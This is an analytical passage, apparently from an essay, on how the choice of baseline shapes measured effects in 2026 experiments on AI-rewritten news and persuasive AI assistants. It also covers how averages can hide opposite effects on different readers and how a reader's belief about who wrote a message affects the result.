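*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) used an original news article as the control. The article was about local officials preparing for disasters without counting on federal help. Language models rewrote it in four versions, combining neutral or extremely emotional wording with balanced or one-sided framing. Three reviewers with expertise in political science gave the rewrites an average of 6.75 out of 7 for faithfulness. Five groups of 45 Americans then read one text each, either the original or one of the rewrites, and rated their emotions from 1 to 5 and the article's bias from 1 to 7.

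In the headline results, disgust was up to 0.74 points higher with the emotional versions than with the original, and anxiety was up to 0.69 points higher. The published averages also allow a comparison with the neutral, balanced version.

| Rating | Emotional version | Average | Effect against the original | Effect against the neutral, balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | Balanced | 3.36 | +0.74 | +0.29 |
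| Disgust | One-sided | 3.36 | +0.74 | +0.29 |
| Anxiety | Balanced | 3.40 | +0.56 | +0.33 |
| Anxiety | One-sided | 3.53 | +0.69 | +0.46 |
| Anger | Balanced | 3.51 | +0.58 | +0.49 |
| Anger | One-sided | 3.18 | +0.25 | +0.16 |
| Perceived bias | Balanced | 5.36 | +0.36 | +0.56 |
| Perceived bias | One-sided | 5.16 | +0.16 | +0.36 |

The effect on disgust shrinks by more than half when the baseline is the neutral, balanced rewrite instead of the original. Readers of the neutral version reported disgust of 3.07, compared with 2.62 for the original, so 0.45 of the 0.74-point increase appeared even without emotional wording. Something else about the rewriting may have caused that part. For example, some rewrites left out quotations, although the instructions didn't ask for this. Comparing two rewrites removes such side effects if both share them, which is also the idea behind rewriting a text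 twice.

Using the neutral reference can also make an effect larger. Readers found the neutral, balanced version less biased than the original, so the emotional versions have a larger effect on perceived bias when measured against the neutral version.

Chance is another possible explanation. The test statistics in the paper imply that disgust ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a difference between two groups of 45 has a margin of error of about half a point either way. The 0.74 difference is clearly above zero, but the 0.29 and 0.45 differences may not be. We therefore can't tell from these data how much of the disgust came from the emotional wording and how much from the rewriting.

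The framing raises a further problem, because the models had instructions to leave opposing views out of the one-sided versions, which changes the content. The neutral, one-sided version is therefore the right reference for isolating the tone of the emotional, one-sided version. Against that reference, the effects are +0.56 for disgust, +0.33 for anxiety and −0.06 for anger. The same article thus has an effect on disgust of 0.74, 0.29 or 0.56, depending on the reference.

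Khatiwada and colleagues used only one article, and they seem to have recruited participants for one version at a time, so the groups may have differed from the start. They discarded 115 of 225 sets of written answers as copied, off-topic, machine-written or otherwise useless, but kept those participants' ratings. They also measured emotions and impressions of the article, not whether readers believed its claims, so none of these numbers measures how presentation affects belief.

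### Warmth can help or hurt

When an experiment presents the same content in several ways, anyone can measure the effect using whichever version suits their question as the baseline. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) comes close to this design. Its 407 participants read about a fictional city planning flood barriers, saw experts recommend setting money aside for the risks, and decided whether to approve that budget. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, using the same prewritten arguments with everyone.

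The assistant was either neutral or warm, with the warm version using greetings, praise and emojis. Its explanations were either general or used analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The experiment measured how far participants' confidence in the experts' assessment shifted. The neutral assistant with general explanations was the most persuasive. Adding warmth or personal analogies alone made it less persuasive, but adding both restored its persuasiveness without exceeding the original level.

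Whether warmth makes an assistant more or less persuasive can therefore depend on the baseline. Suppose the assistant shifts confidence by 20 points in its plain version, 15 with warmth, 14 with personal analogies and 18 with both. (These numbers are invented to match the pattern.) Adding warmth then reduces the shift by 5 points when the baseline is the plain version, but increases it by 4 when the baseline is the version with analogies. An auditor who tested only one of these pairs could conclude that warmth makes an assistant less persuasive or more persuasive, depending on the pair.

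Every answer in all four versions had a one-sentence reply, three bullet points and a closing sentence that encouraged the participant to reconsider the budget. This shared structure may have influenced people a good deal, but comparing the versions can't measure its effect, just as attribution with a black baseline can't give credit to black pixels.

The results for participants' decisions also look different from those for their confidence. In all four groups, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, and Yazan and colleagues detected no difference between the groups. The change was therefore large with the first decision as the baseline, but undetectable when one style was compared with another. No group decided twice without an assistant, though, so some people might have changed their minds anyway.

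*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* provides two baselines in one experiment. Its 320 participants judged whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned above a certain amount. All of them saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Comparing a persuasive explanation with the prediction alone measures the combined effect of its reasons and style. Comparing it with the neutral explanation comes closer to measuring the effect of style, but the model wrote a new explanation for each condition, so the reasons may have differed too. The researchers also acknowledge that the extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which makes them a poor test of persuasiveness alone.

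The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Most persuasion experiments can't check accuracy because they measure opinions that have no agreed correct answer, such as support for a smoking ban. When a correct answer exists, an auditor can measure how large a message's influence was and also check whether it helped the reader.

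### What an average can hide

Merrick and Taly could run their bike-rental model against one reference after another, which let them find large opposite effects behind a small average. An experiment on readers gives only the average. Suppose half the people who read a plain message end up 40% sure of a claim and half 60% sure, and a second group reads a warm version and gives the same answers. The average effect of warmth is zero, but the answers would be the same whether warmth affected nobody or moved everyone by 20 points, half of them up and half down.

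If people's beliefs are more spread out after the warm version than after the plain one, then, chance aside, warmth can't have moved everyone by the same amount. But equal spreads, as in this example, don't rule out opposite effects on different people.

Researchers can also compare kinds of reader. When Bai and colleagues pooled their first two experiments, they found that the AI's messages moved the strongest Democrats about 5 points more than the strongest Republicans. That gap is about twice the average effect, so the strongest Republicans probably moved little or not at all. Argyle and colleagues looked for similar differences between their four methods and found none among people with different starting opinions. But this approach works only for traits that researchers think to measure, and people may disagree about a tone for other reasons. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study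 of chatbots, seven participants commented on the chatbot's warm tone, which four disliked and three liked. Seven people are far too few to generalize to other readers, but their comments show that opposite reactions occur.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), 129 people saw pairs of texts that made the same scientific claim and judged which one sounded more confident. This comparison can show whether people notice a difference in tone, but it can't show what they would have believed after reading only one of the texts, because seeing them side by side draws attention to the wording and gives the claim twice.

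A researcher can present the same claim to a language model in different tones, starting a new conversation each time. Kümpel (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested models this way and found formal tones, commands, appeals to authority and the tone people use with children particularly persuasive. Adults probably wouldn't respond in the same way to being spoken to like children.

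If simulated readers behaved like real ones, researchers could use them to calculate individual effects. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested this with 391 people, who each read three Reddit comments on each of three topics and rated their own position before and after. The models had trouble reproducing how people's positions changed. They also predicted neutral answers too often when estimating what participants thought the public believed. Simulated readers that give too many neutral answers could make a message's style look less influential than it is.

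### Neutral for one reader, cold for another

A black image has the same pixel values for every network, although networks may respond to it differently. Readers of a message also differ in what tone they consider normal. Suppose two people both give a claim 70% after reading an assistant's message. A version in cautious, plain prose would have left the first at 58%, as in the running example. The second is used to friendly chatbots, finds the plain version cold and trusts it less, so it would have left this person at 50%. The presentation effect is 12 points for the first reader and 20 for the second, though the assistant's message left both with the same belief. The 8-point difference comes entirely from how the two readers respond to the plain version.

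Balanced writing has a similar problem. Khatiwada and colleagues cite research on the hostile media effect, in which committed partisans see balanced coverage as biased against their side. In their own experiment, after participants learned that AI had rewritten the article, those who had read the neutral, balanced version were the most concerned about its intent and ethics (4.98 out of 7, against 4.49 for the neutral, one-sided version). The difference isn't statistically reliable, but the result doesn't support the idea that readers accept a neutral rewrite as neutral.

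An auditor could try to find out what each reader considers normal. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether people pick up the language they read. Participants described a human-chatbot conversation before and after reading material that either did or didn't describe AI in human terms. A similar writing task could show how warm or formal a reader's own language is before they see a message. If people do pick up the style they read, their idea of normal will change as they use AI assistants, and a reference that seemed neutral one year might seem cold a few years later.

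Readers also respond to who they think is writing. In a study described by Stanford, Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave participants the same message opposing their view and changed only the stated author. People were more open to the argument when they thought an AI had written it. A same-facts experiment therefore has to control for the perceived author as well as content and presentation. In Bai and colleagues' study of the assault weapons ban, 94% of those who read an AI's message thought a human had written it, whereas people who use an assistant normally know they are talking to an AI.

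This complicates the comparison between an assistant's message and a human adviser's version of the same facts. If readers know who wrote each one, some of the measured difference will come from the author's identity. Hiding who wrote them isolates the style, but the measured effect may differ from the effect on readers who know they are reading an AI's message.
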